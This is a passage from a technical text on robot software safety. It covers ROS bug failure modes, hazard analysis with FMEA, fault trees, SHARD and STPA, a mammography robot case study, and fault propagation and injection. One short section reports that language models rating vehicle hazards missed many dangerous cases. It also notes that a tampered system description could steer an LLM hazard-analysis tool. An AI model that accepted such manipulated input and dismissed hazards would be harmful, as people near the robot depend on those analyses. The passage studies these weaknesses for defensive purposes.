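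The translation also has to name the output. Chen and colleagues report a controller whose odometry, its running estimate of the robot's movement, gave the turning speed with the opposite sign. Like the Kobuki bug, this is a wrong value, but an error in the movement estimate can mislead the navigation software, whereas the Kobuki bug directly turned the wheels the wrong way.

In a third Kobuki bug, a bad topic remapping made the base ignore velocity commands, so it could not move. The commands themselves could have been correct. The failure was an omission on the topic the driver was listening to and a commission on the topic where the commands were sent. The commission would matter if another node subscribed to that topic.

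Two more Kobuki bugs involve SIGTERM, the signal that asks a Linux program to shut down. In one, the program ignored the signal, so an operator could not use it to stop a robot that had started to behave dangerously. Any movement command the program sends after the signal is a commission. In the other, the software lacked the signal handlers it needed to shut down safely. Linux normally ends a program without a handler immediately, so the node could exit before sending a final zero-velocity command, which would be an omission. A bug tracker might reasonably file both as "shutdown bug", even though their failure modes differ.

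In 2019 a user of Navigation2, a widely used ROS navigation package, reported that the robot kept moving after someone pressed "cancel". According to Chen and colleagues, the request crashed the control module, and the robot continued even after colliding with an obstacle. The crash was dangerous because the module never sent the command to stop. This was an omission at the module's output and a wrong value at the wheels, where the speed should have been zero.

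In the hospital robot's cancelled delivery, an omission by the planner likewise led to a wrong value at the wheels. One incident can therefore need two entries, one for each component.

The last bug is also from Navigation2. The robot should have replanned its path once a second, but didn't because of a mistake in its behaviour tree, the structure that selects its next action. When an obstacle suddenly blocked the way, the robot stayed in front of it for a long time before computing a new path, so the planner's failure mode is "late".

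Whether the next component is also late depends on how it gets its data. Pumfrey distinguishes a channel, where the reader waits for new data, from a pool, where the reader takes whatever is there. A ROS service is like a channel, while a node that stores the latest message from a topic and reads it when needed is using a pool. If the planner is late, that node keeps running on time with an old path, so its failure mode is wrong value. Weaver and colleagues also treat stale data as a value problem. The delivery robot travels another 1.2 m along the corridor for each second it uses an old path.

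### From bug class to failure mode

The table below sorts bugs from the two studies by the fault classes of the ROBUST collection. Neither team used the five failure modes, so bugs are assigned to them using the definitions above, and some assignments are debatable. A dash means that neither study has a clear example of that combination, though it may still occur.

| Fault class | Omission | Commission | Early | Late | Wrong value |
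|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General programming | Infinite loop blocks access to MAVROS parameters | False collision warnings near obstacles | Motoman arm can resume immediately from a pause | Navigation2 replans too slowly | Kobuki turns the wrong way |
| Build and deployment | Missing package crashes TurtleBot's image node, so no images arrive | – | – | – | – |
| Run-time configuration | Kobuki's velocity commands go to the wrong topic | – | – | – | Navigation2 applies a disabled option and computes too small a turning radius |
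| Concurrency | Two MAVROS callbacks wait for each other forever | Kobuki software ignores SIGTERM | – | Navigation2 node wastes processor time registering itself in a loop | MAVROS sends joint positions without a timestamp |
| Evolution | Mismatched names leave MAVROS unresponsive | Kobuki shows the same data twice under different names | – | – | – |
| Models | MoveIt2 leaves an obstacle out of its collision check | – | – | – | MAVROS reports position (x, y, z) as (x, x, x) |
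| Systems | Kobuki driver can crash when someone unplugs the USB cable | – | – | – | Kobuki reports the wrong battery state |

Concurrency faults appear under four failure modes, and omissions come from all seven fault classes. Neither a bug's fault class nor its failure mode is therefore enough to work out the other.

The classification of the only early failure is debatable. The Motoman arm could resume at once because a safety feature was missing, but if the operator had not asked it to resume, the movement would be a commission failure. Early failures may be scarce partly because ROS nodes can read so much of their data whenever they need it, and Pumfrey's table marks "early" as not applicable to data in a pool.

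A single fault can also cause different failure modes over time. One bug in the geometry2 library leaked about 15 megabytes of memory per second, which would use up 4 gigabytes of free memory in less than five minutes. As memory runs short, the system slows down and its outputs become late, then it crashes and the outputs stop. A two-minute test might not reveal either failure.

The bug class is still worth keeping because developers need it to fix the bug. Each failure mode should link to its tracker entry and state the output, the size or duration of the deviation, and the conditions under which it occurs. For the cancelled delivery, the planner's entry could read: "Velocity command: omission for 2.5 s after a cancellation during route planning; driver repeats the last command."

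### A finer taxonomy

Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues give much more detail in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*. They collected failure modes from eight earlier publications and kept those that describe how a software function fails. They excluded deadlocks and memory failures because these are causes, and crashes and hangs because these are effects on the whole program. The abstract gives 29 failure modes, but the tables list 28, some with more specific variants.

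| Group | Number | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 6 | Missing operation; incorrect operation; additional operation; no voting between inputs; incorrect voting; wrong handling of a detected failure |
| Interaction | 7 | Wrong function called; no next function called; no priority among concurrent functions; incorrect priority; failure specific to a communication protocol; unexpected interaction with an input–output board; failed interaction with a file or database |
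| Timing | 4 | Output at the wrong time, such as early, late, out of sequence or never; wrong output rate; wrong duration; periodic function wrongly scheduled |
| Value | 11 | No value; incorrect value; value out of range; frozen value; noisy or imprecise value; wrong data type; not a number or infinite; wrong elements in an array; correct value rejected; incorrect value accepted; no validity check |

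The timing and value groups mostly refine the five modes. Many entries in the other two groups describe what happens inside a component. If a function fails to compare three sensors and take a vote, its output may look normal as long as the sensors agree. When they disagree, the failure is likely to appear as a wrong value. The other two groups are therefore more useful as a list of causes to look for. The records of a ROS robot also need to include crashes, because one node can crash while the others keep running. An engineer can record this as an omission at all of that node's outputs.

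The extra detail is useful when two variants need different protection. Suppose the delivery robot's navigation software slows down if the distance to an obstacle is less than 2 m. A simple range check can reject a value outside the sensor's range. A frozen value of 5 m passes that check and arrives on time, so detecting it requires checking that the readings change. If the value is "not a number", the special value that computers use for an undefined result, the comparison "less than 2" is false in most programming languages, so the robot would not slow down.

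Restating bugs this way is time-consuming, as Thieme and colleagues acknowledge. They tried their taxonomy on a program of about 1,000 lines that helps people operate an underwater vehicle without collisions. A developer and a risk analyst found 36 failure modes in one of its five main functions, which fetches data twice a second, and their table omits some of the value-related ones. They listed orientation errors of 15 and 30 degrees separately because the consequences may differ.

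Pumfrey had already found that a detailed taxonomy can hinder analysis. In a trial on an aircraft system, a team started with a table of failure types refined for each kind of data. The members argued over the wording and kept revising it, and then had to revisit finished pages. They said they would rather have used the six basic classes, and Pumfrey dropped the refined table. The trial had other problems, including awkward design drawings, so it doesn't prove that finer taxonomies always slow people down.

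A sensible compromise is to apply the five modes to every output and add finer variants only for outputs that can contribute to a hazard. For the delivery robot, that means adding them for the velocity command but not for the delivery log.

### Hard cases

Intermittent output shows why a failure mode needs a duration. Suppose the planner sends ten velocity commands a second and the driver repeats the last one until another arrives. If every second command goes missing, the robot drives 0.24 m on each command it receives. If 50 in a row go missing, it drives about 6 m on one old command. Both cases could lose 50 commands out of 100, and Pumfrey consistently classifies both as a series of omissions because he treats each transmission as a separate service. The record also needs the length of the longest gap, because the danger depends on it.

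Correct values with wrong timestamps are harder to classify. In the MAVROS bug in the table, the joint positions had no timestamp, so receivers ignored them as stale. The timestamp is part of the message, so the failure mode at MAVROS is wrong value, even if every joint position is right. The effect on the receivers is the same as an omission.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. If the delivery robot's localisation node puts the current time on a position that is half a second old, the robot may already be 0.6 m further on, and the message looks normal. Recording whether the receiver can detect the wrong value would help here. Pumfrey's team had trouble with this distinction because "detectable" could mean either that somebody could build a check or that the design already had one. A record for a safety argument should state which check exists, if any.

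The scheme is weakest when two outputs are acceptable separately but unsafe together. Suppose the manufacturer adds a shorter scanner field of 0.6 m for narrow doorways, where the robot slows to 1.0 m/s. At that speed it stops in 0.53 m, so the shorter field is long enough for a person standing still. But if the software selects this field while the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.72 m to stop. Both settings are permitted, so an engineer who examines each output separately may find nothing wrong.

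The solution is to write a requirement for the combination: the software may select the shorter field only after the measured speed has fallen to 1.0 m/s. Selecting it sooner is then an ordinary early failure. But somebody has to notice the connection first, and the five words don't help much with that. Pumfrey's team found some data flows so interrelated that it was almost impossible to analyse one alone. The safety calculations are a good place to start. Speed, response time, braking and field length jointly determine whether the robot stops in time, so an engineer should examine together the outputs that set them.

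## Finding the failure modes that can hurt someone

Restating the delivery robot's bugs as failure modes produces a long list, but most entries can't injure anyone. An entry is a hazardous software failure mode only if it can cause or contribute to a named hazard. A late line in the delivery log is harmless, but a late braking command may not be, depending on how late it is and whether the person ahead is standing or walking.

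Engineers have several established methods for identifying which failures can hurt someone. Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 doesn't prescribe a technique for identifying hazards, so a team has to choose one and be ready to defend the choice.

### From a part to its effects: FMEA

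In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a design part by part and work out what happens if each one fails. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divide the work into four steps. The team sets the scope, lists the failure modes of each block, determines their causes and effects, and rates each one for severity, occurrence and chance of detection. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number. Two rows for the delivery robot might look like this, with ratings from 1 to 10 and 10 as the worst:

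| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scanner | Omission: misses a person in the field | Dirty window | No protective stop; robot hits the person | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Safety scanner | Commission: reports a person who isn't there | Reflections from a polished floor | Robot halts | 3 | 10 | 2 | 60 |

A team that worked down the list by priority number would deal with the nuisance stops before the collision. Sorting by severity first is safer. For software, the occurrence rating also has little basis, because nobody can look up how often the conditions that trigger a systematic failure will arise.

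FMEA's strength is that every part gets a row, and the five failure modes fit into the second column. But it needs a fairly detailed design, and engineers usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations. They can also miss hazards that need no failure. If the delivery robot runs into a visitor while all its parts are working, no row describes the accident. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work showing that an analysis based on a block diagram is good at catching failing components but covers the robot's tasks poorly.

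### From a hazard to its causes: fault trees

A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to its causes. Engineers put the unwanted event at the top, find the events that could cause it, and join them with AND or OR gates. They keep breaking events down until they reach basic ones, then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event.

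Suppose the delivery robot's navigation software relies on the safety scanner to see obstacles. A small tree would be:

```
Robot hits a person standing in its path
AND
 |-- Navigation drives towards the person
 |     OR
 |      |-- N: planner ignores a detected obstacle
 |      |-- S: scanner misses the person
 |
 |-- Protective stop does not stop the robot in time
       OR
        |-- S: scanner misses the person
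        |-- C: braking command missing or too late
        |-- B: brakes too weak
```

In Boolean terms, the top event is:

(N or S) and (S or C or B) = S, or (N and C), or (N and B)

The combination "N and S" is removed because S is enough by itself. One scanner failure defeats both navigation and the protective stop, so they are not two independent layers of protection. An FMEA of the navigation software alone could easily miss this.

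For hardware, engineers can also assign probabilities to a fault tree's basic events and calculate the probability of the top event. This rarely works for robot software. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, describe a search-and-rescue robot for which fault trees gave useful insights. However, failure rates for software modules and probabilities of human error were very hard to find, and even published hardware failure rates may not hold in a disaster area.

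The bigger limitation is that somebody has to name the hazard before building the tree. The tree above is about a person standing still, and more work on its branches won't make it cover a person who is walking.

### Guide words: HAZOP and SHARD

Engineers can use guide words to look for hazards that nobody has named yet. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow and temperature. Combining "reverse" with "flow", for example, prompts the team to consider whether a product might run backwards through a pipe. The team then records the deviation, its possible causes and consequences, existing safeguards, and any action required.

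SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a version of HAZOP for software. Engineers choose a flow of data between components and use the five failure modes as guide words. If a deviation is plausible and potentially hazardous, they check whether the design already protects against it, and recommend a change if it doesn't. Here is a SHARD worksheet for the commands from the delivery robot's safety controller to the brakes:

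| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Effects | Detection and protection | Design recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No braking command with a person in the field | Controller program hangs | Robot drives into the person | None | Make brakes engage when the controller goes silent |
| Commission | Braking command with nobody in the field | Reflections | Robot halts and may block the corridor | Staff notice | Record and investigate each stop |
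| Early | Brakes released before the person has left | Release depends on a timer | Robot moves off into the person | None | Require a clear field before release |
| Late | Total reaction time over 0.43 s | Overloaded processor | Robot needs more than 1.0 m to stop | Timing test before delivery | Monitor reaction time in use |
| Value | Braking weaker than 0.95 m/s² | Wrong setting after a repair | Robot needs more than 1.0 m to stop | None | Test braking after every repair |

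The two thresholds come from the stopping distance. Normal braking takes 0.48 m, which leaves 1.0 − 0.48 = 0.52 m of the field for the robot's reaction. At 1.2 m/s, the robot covers that distance in 0.52 / 1.2 = 0.43 s, so it must react within that time. With the normal reaction time of 0.2 s, it has 0.76 m left for braking and needs a deceleration of at least 1.2² / (2 × 0.76) = 0.95 m/s². Without such numbers, a worksheet tends to contain phrases like "may cause collision", which don't help a developer decide how fast the code has to be.

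Reviewers should also check whether each recommendation addresses the cause in the same row. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, applies HAZOP and then fault trees to driverless haulers in a quarry. In one row, a hauler receives the wrong mission or path and could enter an area where people are working. The listed causes include a wrong command from a site manager, but the recommendation is an efficient networking protocol, which would not prevent or correct a wrong command.

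HAZOP may be manageable even though it can produce a great many deviations. Guiochet applied guide words to diagrams of a robotic walking aid and two mobile industrial robots with arms. One analyst did most of the work on each robot, in less than half a person-month, and experts then checked the results. For the walking aid, the analysis covered every hazard from an earlier workshop and added new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an intervention.

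| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations given a meaning | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial robot | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Walking aid | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| Second industrial robot | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

The totals exclude an extra analysis of the walking aid's operating modes. Guiochet describes the three projects as similar in complexity, yet the share of deviations that the analysts found meaningful ranged from 6% to 45%. Each project had a different analyst, so the variation may reflect differences between the analysts as much as differences between the robots. This possibility is a good reason to have a second person repeat part of any HAZOP.

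The hazards a team finds with guide words also depend on the description it applies them to. Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed earlier analyses of service robots and found that these mostly covered the robot's own tasks, leaving out people and objects it might encounter. They therefore proposed surveying the robot's environment with a separate set of guide words. For the delivery robot, this survey might identify a child climbing on the robot or a bed coming out of a lift. A diagram of the medicine delivery task would omit both because they are not part of the task.

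### Unsafe control actions: STPA

Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every component may work as designed. Engineers treat the robot and the people around it as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The analysis has four main steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards, and draw a diagram of who or what controls what.
2. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
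3. Work out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about, including through missing feedback or a controller's mistaken picture of the situation.
4. Write a constraint that prevents it.

The hospital's technician is one of the delivery robot's controllers, because he sets the length of the scanner's field. An unsafe control action would be "technician sets the field to 0.6 m while the speed limit is 1.2 m/s". He might do this because he sees the nuisance stops every day, but no display shows him that the robot needs 0.72 m to stop. The constraint might be that the set-up program must reject any field shorter than the stopping distance. It would be hard to derive this constraint from an FMEA of the robot's parts, which wouldn't cover the technician's actions.

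In STPA, engineers can only analyse the controllers and feedback they have drawn, so the analysis omits any cleaner or maintenance contractor they forgot to include. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. Guiochet objects that it doesn't model scenarios of use, and that it is unclear what calling a user a "controller" means when a person and a robot are in physical contact. For example, a patient leaning on a walking aid isn't really issuing commands to it.

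### When the person is walking

Another unsafe control action for the delivery robot is "safety controller starts braking only when a person walking towards the robot is 1.0 m away". It comes from the missing requirement that caused the collision with the visitor who was looking at a phone.

Take a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The robot comes to rest 1.0 s after detection, made up of 0.2 s of reaction and 0.8 s of braking. The person keeps walking during all of this time, so the field has to cover both movements:

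0.24 + 0.48 + 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 2.32 m

The field must therefore grow from 1.0 m to about 2.3 m. With the original field, the robot would still be moving at 0.95 m/s when it and the visitor met, about 0.36 s after detection. The longer field gives the robot time to stop before a visitor who never looks up bumps into it.

Delay also matters more when the person is moving, because each extra 0.1 s of reaction time uses up 0.28 m instead of 0.12 m. A total reaction time of 0.43 s, which is just acceptable for a person standing still, would require a field of almost 3 m, and a 2.32 m field has no room for any delay.

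A longer field will make the robot stop more often in a busy corridor. The manufacturer could instead keep the 1.0 m field and limit the robot to about 0.48 m/s, less than half its present speed. The robot could also slow down only when the scanner detects someone beyond the field. This would work well for deliveries, but slowing down would then be part of the safety function and need its own analysis.

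### MammoBot

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley et al., 2026) combines SHARD and STPA to analyse MammoBot, a research prototype with two arms that physically support patients during breast X-rays. Some patients, including many wheelchair users, can't hold the required positions, and staff can't hold them in place because of the radiation. Force sensors in the robot's wrists limit how hard it pushes, and thermal cameras track the patient's posture without taking recognisable pictures.

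The researchers first drew a diagram of the whole procedure, with help from radiographers, roboticists, people with lived experience and a spinal injuries charity. It covers, in order, starting the robot, detecting the patient's posture, planning the movement, positioning the arms, taking the X-ray and releasing the patient. They also wrote 19 requirements before analysing any hazards, which later made it possible to see what the analysis had changed.

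They then applied the SHARD guide words to each action and decision in the diagram, skipping any guide words that made no sense there. For some yes-or-no decisions, "early" and "late" added nothing to "missing" or "wrong". This gave 77 deviations. The researchers rated 33 of them "high", meaning they could credibly lead to harm, unsafe movement, unintended radiation or operation outside safety limits.

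| Guide word | Deviations | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18 | 7 |
| Commission | 18 | 8 |
| Early | 12 | 7 |
| Late | 14 | 2 |
| Value | 15 | 9 |

More than half of the early deviations were rated high, including moving the arms before the patient is ready and releasing a patient who still needs support. Most late deviations were only annoying. The two late deviations rated high were late detection of a fault and a late response to a request to stop. The same distinction is useful for the delivery robot, where a late route delays the robot by a few minutes but a late braking command can injure someone.

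The researchers limited the STPA to actions by radiographers and patients because SHARD had already covered the technical side. They found 35 unsafe control actions and rated 19 of them high. A radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or take the X-ray before the patient is still. A patient might move before the arms have returned to a safe position, or be unable to signal pain. The researchers also listed seven errors that could happen at almost any stage, such as misreading the robot's status or trusting the automation too much.

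As a result, the researchers changed all 19 original requirements and added eight. Originally, the robot only had to respond to a radiographer's command within a second. Now it may carry out a command only after start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready. The X-ray stays locked until the patient and arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. After an interruption, the robot must recheck the posture, planned movement and patient's readiness. If it detects a fault, it must go into a low-force, relaxed posture, because freezing could leave a patient trapped in an uncomfortable position.

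Such requirements can conflict. The new condition on commands, if applied literally, would also block a radiographer's "stop" until the patient was ready. Another requirement prevents this by giving stop requests their own high-priority channel that nothing can bypass. The locks may also make patients wait longer in a tiring position, so the team will have to test whether the procedure becomes too slow for them.

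Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misread states, not from component failures. The examples support this, but the paper doesn't count hazards by origin. The choice of methods also affected the result, since an STPA of human actions is bound to find human misunderstandings but unlikely to find broken sensors. For the same reason, the study can't show which method is better. It does show that using both was useful, because 13 of the 27 changed or new requirements came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both.

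The researchers acknowledge that their analysis relies on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement. Nobody has yet shown that the new requirements prevent injuries in a working clinic.

### Comparing the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in an experiment with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method before using it, and each group then handed in a shared list of software safety requirements.

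| Method | Mean recall | Types of requirement covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.443 | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best but took the longest, and its lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10% per minute of work. The term "recall" also overstates what the researchers measured. They divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to exactly 1, so a requirement that students found with two methods probably counted twice. A requirement that everybody missed didn't count at all. The figures therefore show which method produced the longest lists, but we can't use them to work out what share of the real hazards the students found.

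The study also had only three group lists per method, all from beginners. An experienced engineer with a good fault tree might do much better than a student with STPA. Still, the results fit what one would expect, since a fault tree is meant to explain a known hazard, not to generate a broad list of requirements.

For the delivery robot, a reasonable plan is to start with STPA and a survey of the wards, use SHARD on the data flows that affect movement, and draw fault trees for the worst hazards. An FMEA can cover the scanner, brakes and other hardware. A small team that can't do all of this should at least combine one method that starts from the robot's outputs with one that includes people.

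### Language models as analysts

Language models can fill in a hazard worksheet in seconds. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, using 1,000 for the final test. All the cases involved a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. Each model saw three solved examples, then described the hazard and rated its severity, how often the situation arises, and how well people could control it. Under the car standard ISO 26262, these ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

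The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk but much worse at explaining how the hazardous event would come about, where the best score was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also did badly on the final risk class, with a best macro-F1 of 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The human reviewers had agreed on about 90% of their annotations before settling the rest, so disagreement among experts can't explain most of the gap.

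Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous mistake more common. The share of cases that they wrongly put in the class with no special safety requirements rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For the strictest class in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet some models became more accurate overall. The class with no special requirements is very common in the data, so a model can probably gain accuracy by choosing it more often. A team testing a language model for this work should therefore count missed hazards separately.

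Newer models may well do better, and cars differ from delivery robots. But the results suggest that, for now, a model can add rows to a worksheet but only a person should dismiss any. People should also make their own list first, because it is hard to think of what is missing from one that already looks complete.

The software around the model needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a constitution (the tool's governing rules) that changes between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A team that uses such a tool should at least save the exact input and model version with each result, so that somebody can investigate if the analysis turns out to have missed a hazard.

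### The delivery robot's list

At the end of the analysis, the team should have a list that links each hazardous failure mode to a hazard and states when it becomes dangerous. Part of the delivery robot's list might be:

| Output and failure mode | Hazard | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Braking command: late | Robot moves towards a person without enough room to stop | Reaction time exceeds 0.43 s for a person standing still, or less for someone approaching |
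| Velocity command: omission while the driver repeats the last one | Robot keeps driving after a cancellation | Somebody is in an area that the scanner doesn't monitor |
| Turning command: wrong value in reverse | Robot backs towards people it can't detect | Somebody is beside or behind it |
| Field selection: 0.6 m field chosen too early | Field is shorter than the stopping distance | Speed is above 1.07 m/s, even if the person is standing still |
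| Delivery log: any failure mode | None | No movement depends on the log |

The last row is there because the team also needs a reason for deciding that something is harmless. If a developer later uses the log to decide which corridors are quiet enough for full speed, that reason will no longer hold, and the team will know which entry to reopen.

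## Tracing how a failure spreads, and testing it by fault injection

A wrong velocity command can't hurt anyone until it reaches the wheels through the base driver and motors. Each component on the way may absorb the failure or turn it into a different one. Engineers first trace this spread on paper, using rules for each component. They then inject faults into the running robot to test those rules.

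### Rules for each component

The Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC) takes two inputs: a diagram of the components and their connections, and a set of rules for each component. A rule pairs a failure mode at an input with the failure mode it causes at an output. Procter and Feiler (2018), in *The AADL Error Library*, report that Wallace, who devised the calculus, modelled his failure classes on a use of HAZOP for software, so the five failure modes fit it well. Four rules for the delivery robot might be:

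```
Creates     planner:  (program crashes)              -> velocity command: omission
Transforms  planner:  position: late                 -> velocity command: wrong value
Passes on   driver:   velocity command: wrong value  -> wheel motion: wrong value
Absorbs     planner:  position: early                -> no failure
```

The planner transforms a late position into a wrong value because it plans on time with the old position.

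The calculation starts by assuming that every connection is free of failures. It applies all the rules, records which failure modes appear on which connections, and repeats this until nothing new appears. It always ends, even if the diagram has loops, because the numbers of connections and failure modes are finite. Loops are common in robot software. For example, the wheels change the robot's position, which is fed back to the planner. The result is a list of the failure modes that can reach each connection. Paige, Rose and colleagues describe an automated version in *FPTC* that works out the failure behaviour of a whole system from that of its components.

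The list doesn't include how likely a failure is or how long it lasts. *Probabilistic Failure Propagation and Transformation Analysis* (Ge, Paige and McDermid, 2009) presents a version with probabilities. It is more useful for hardware than for software, because software failure rates are so hard to find.

### When the planner crashes

If the delivery robot's planner crashes while the robot is moving at full speed, the planner stops sending velocity commands, which is an omission. The base driver keeps applying the last command it received, so the failure becomes a commission at the wheels, which keep turning although no running program is commanding them to. The robot continues until something entering the scanner's field triggers the protective stop or somebody presses the emergency stop.

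A timeout in the driver limits the damage. If the driver brakes once a command is 0.5 s old, the robot travels this far after the last command:

1.2 × 0.5 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 m

The robot stops after 1.3 s. The protective stop still works for a person standing ahead and needs only 0.72 m. The timeout matters more to people outside the scanner's field, such as a patient beside the robot when it crashes halfway through a turn.

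A timeout of 0.2 s would cut the distance to 0.72 m. But the planner sends ten commands a second, so one lost message followed by a slightly late one would halt the robot, and the ward already has too many nuisance stops.

The timeout protects only against missing messages. If the planning thread hangs while another thread keeps publishing the last command, the driver receives a new message every tenth of a second and the timeout never expires. This failure is a wrong value, specifically a frozen one, and it needs its own rule and protection. One option is to include a counter in each message that increases only when the planner finishes a new calculation.

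In the cancelled delivery, the unwanted motion counted as a wrong value because the planner was supposed to send the driver a command for zero speed. Here the driver isn't supposed to receive any command, so the motion counts as a commission. The distinction is thin, and either label would be reasonable for some incidents. A team should write down which one it uses, because software that traces failures matches them by name.

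### The error annex of AADL

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard notation for describing a system's software and hardware in one model, and its error annex lets engineers attach propagation rules to that model. Feiler, Hudak and colleagues (2016), in *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2*, explain the three types of rule, which correspond to those in FPTC. An error source creates a failure, an error path passes it on in the same or another form, and an error sink absorbs it. (The annex uses "error" for faults and failures alike.) Slightly simplified, the planner crash looks like this:

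```
planner   crash:    error source  velocity_cmd {ServiceOmission}
driver    runs_on:  error path    velocity_cmd {ServiceOmission}
                                  -> wheel_motion {ServiceCommission}
```

Tools can trace each source of failure through the model to its effects, and use the same rules to generate hazard tables and fault trees. Doing these analyses by hand takes so much work that teams often do them only once and don't update them when the design changes.

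For each component, the model also lists the failures it may send and those it is prepared to receive, so a tool can check whether the receiving component is prepared for each failure the sender may pass on. Feiler and colleagues give an example based on a real occurrence in an aircraft. A navigation unit supplies airspeed to the flight management system, whose designers have prepared for missing data. During a vibration test, two circuit boards touch and corrupt the airspeed without interrupting it. The engineer in the laboratory assumes that somebody has already dealt with this and only records it in the unit's model. When the tool next compares the two models, it flags corrupted airspeed as a failure that the flight management system doesn't handle.

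If engineers give a component no rules, the tool assumes the worst case, in which the component can create every failure declared at its outputs and passes every incoming failure to every output. A half-finished model therefore produces far too many warnings, which is better than too few.

The annex also covers failures that spread through shared hardware. A failing processor affects every program on it, and programs within one process can corrupt each other's memory. This changes one row in the delivery robot's list of hazards, which dismisses all failures of the delivery log because no movement depends on the log's contents. If the logging program runs on the planner's computer and leaks memory, it can still slow the planner until velocity commands come late. The row should therefore cover only the log's output, with a separate entry for the program's use of memory and processor time.

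Procter and Feiler describe the annex's library of failure types, which distinguishes the loss of a single message, of a run of messages, and of the whole service. For the driver, one lost command is harmless but a run of five or more triggers the timeout, so the two cases need different rules.

All these checks compare declarations with each other. If an engineer declares the driver an error sink because the specification calls for a timeout, the model will pass even if nobody programmed the timeout.

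### Component fault trees and time

An ordinary fault tree follows the chain of causes, which may run back and forth between components, so replacing one component can mean redrawing much of the tree. Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel, in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*, proposed drawing a small tree for each component and connecting the trees through ports, in the same way as the components themselves. The driver's tree might be:

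```
OUTPUT  wheel motion: commission
OR
 |-- AND
 |     |-- INPUT  velocity command: omission
 |     |-- T: timeout missing or broken
 |
 |-- D: driver creates motion by itself
```

In the planner's tree, the omission has one cause, a crash (P). Connecting the two trees gives (P and T) or D, so a crash is dangerous only if the timeout is also broken (T), whereas a driver fault (D) is dangerous by itself.

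According to *ArChes* (2021), component fault trees can express exactly as much as ordinary fault trees, and deleting their ports turns them into ordinary ones. Their advantage is that they are easier to maintain. *Automated compositional safety analysis using component fault trees* (2015) generates the connections between ports automatically, so engineers can repeat the analysis after each change to the design.

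The formula above treats a working timeout as complete protection, but the robot still travels 1.08 m. A timeout of 5 s would give the same tree, even though the robot would travel about 6.5 m.

In *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, Bozzano (2017) argues that fault trees and FMEA don't fully support timing analysis, and describes timed failure propagation graphs as an alternative. These graphs link failures to their effects, and each link has a delay and may be active only in certain modes. Engineers have used them for the Solar Orbiter satellite. In a graph of the planner crash, the link from missing commands to unwanted motion would be active only while the robot is driving. The robot would start braking after 0.5 s and stop 0.8 s later. Someone still has to supply these delays, and on an ordinary Linux computer they vary with the load.

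### Where to inject, when, and what to count

Each rule so far is an assumption about how a component responds to an incoming failure. Fault injection tests these assumptions by causing the failure deliberately and measuring the component's output. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, lists fault injection as a frequent complement to long simulations, repeated scenarios and real-world trials.

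*Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (Winter, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes compile-time injection, which changes the program's code, from run-time injection, which corrupts instructions or memory as the program runs. In ROS, faults are easier to inject between nodes. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes tests on a simulated TurtleBot3 that passed sensor messages through an extra node that could corrupt, drop or delay them. The racing-car software in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) uses a similar relay, which republishes messages unchanged until someone switches a fault on. On the delivery robot, a relay could test the whole navigation software but not the protective stop, because the stop signal does not travel over a ROS topic. Testing the stop requires injecting faults at the scanner or in the safety controller.

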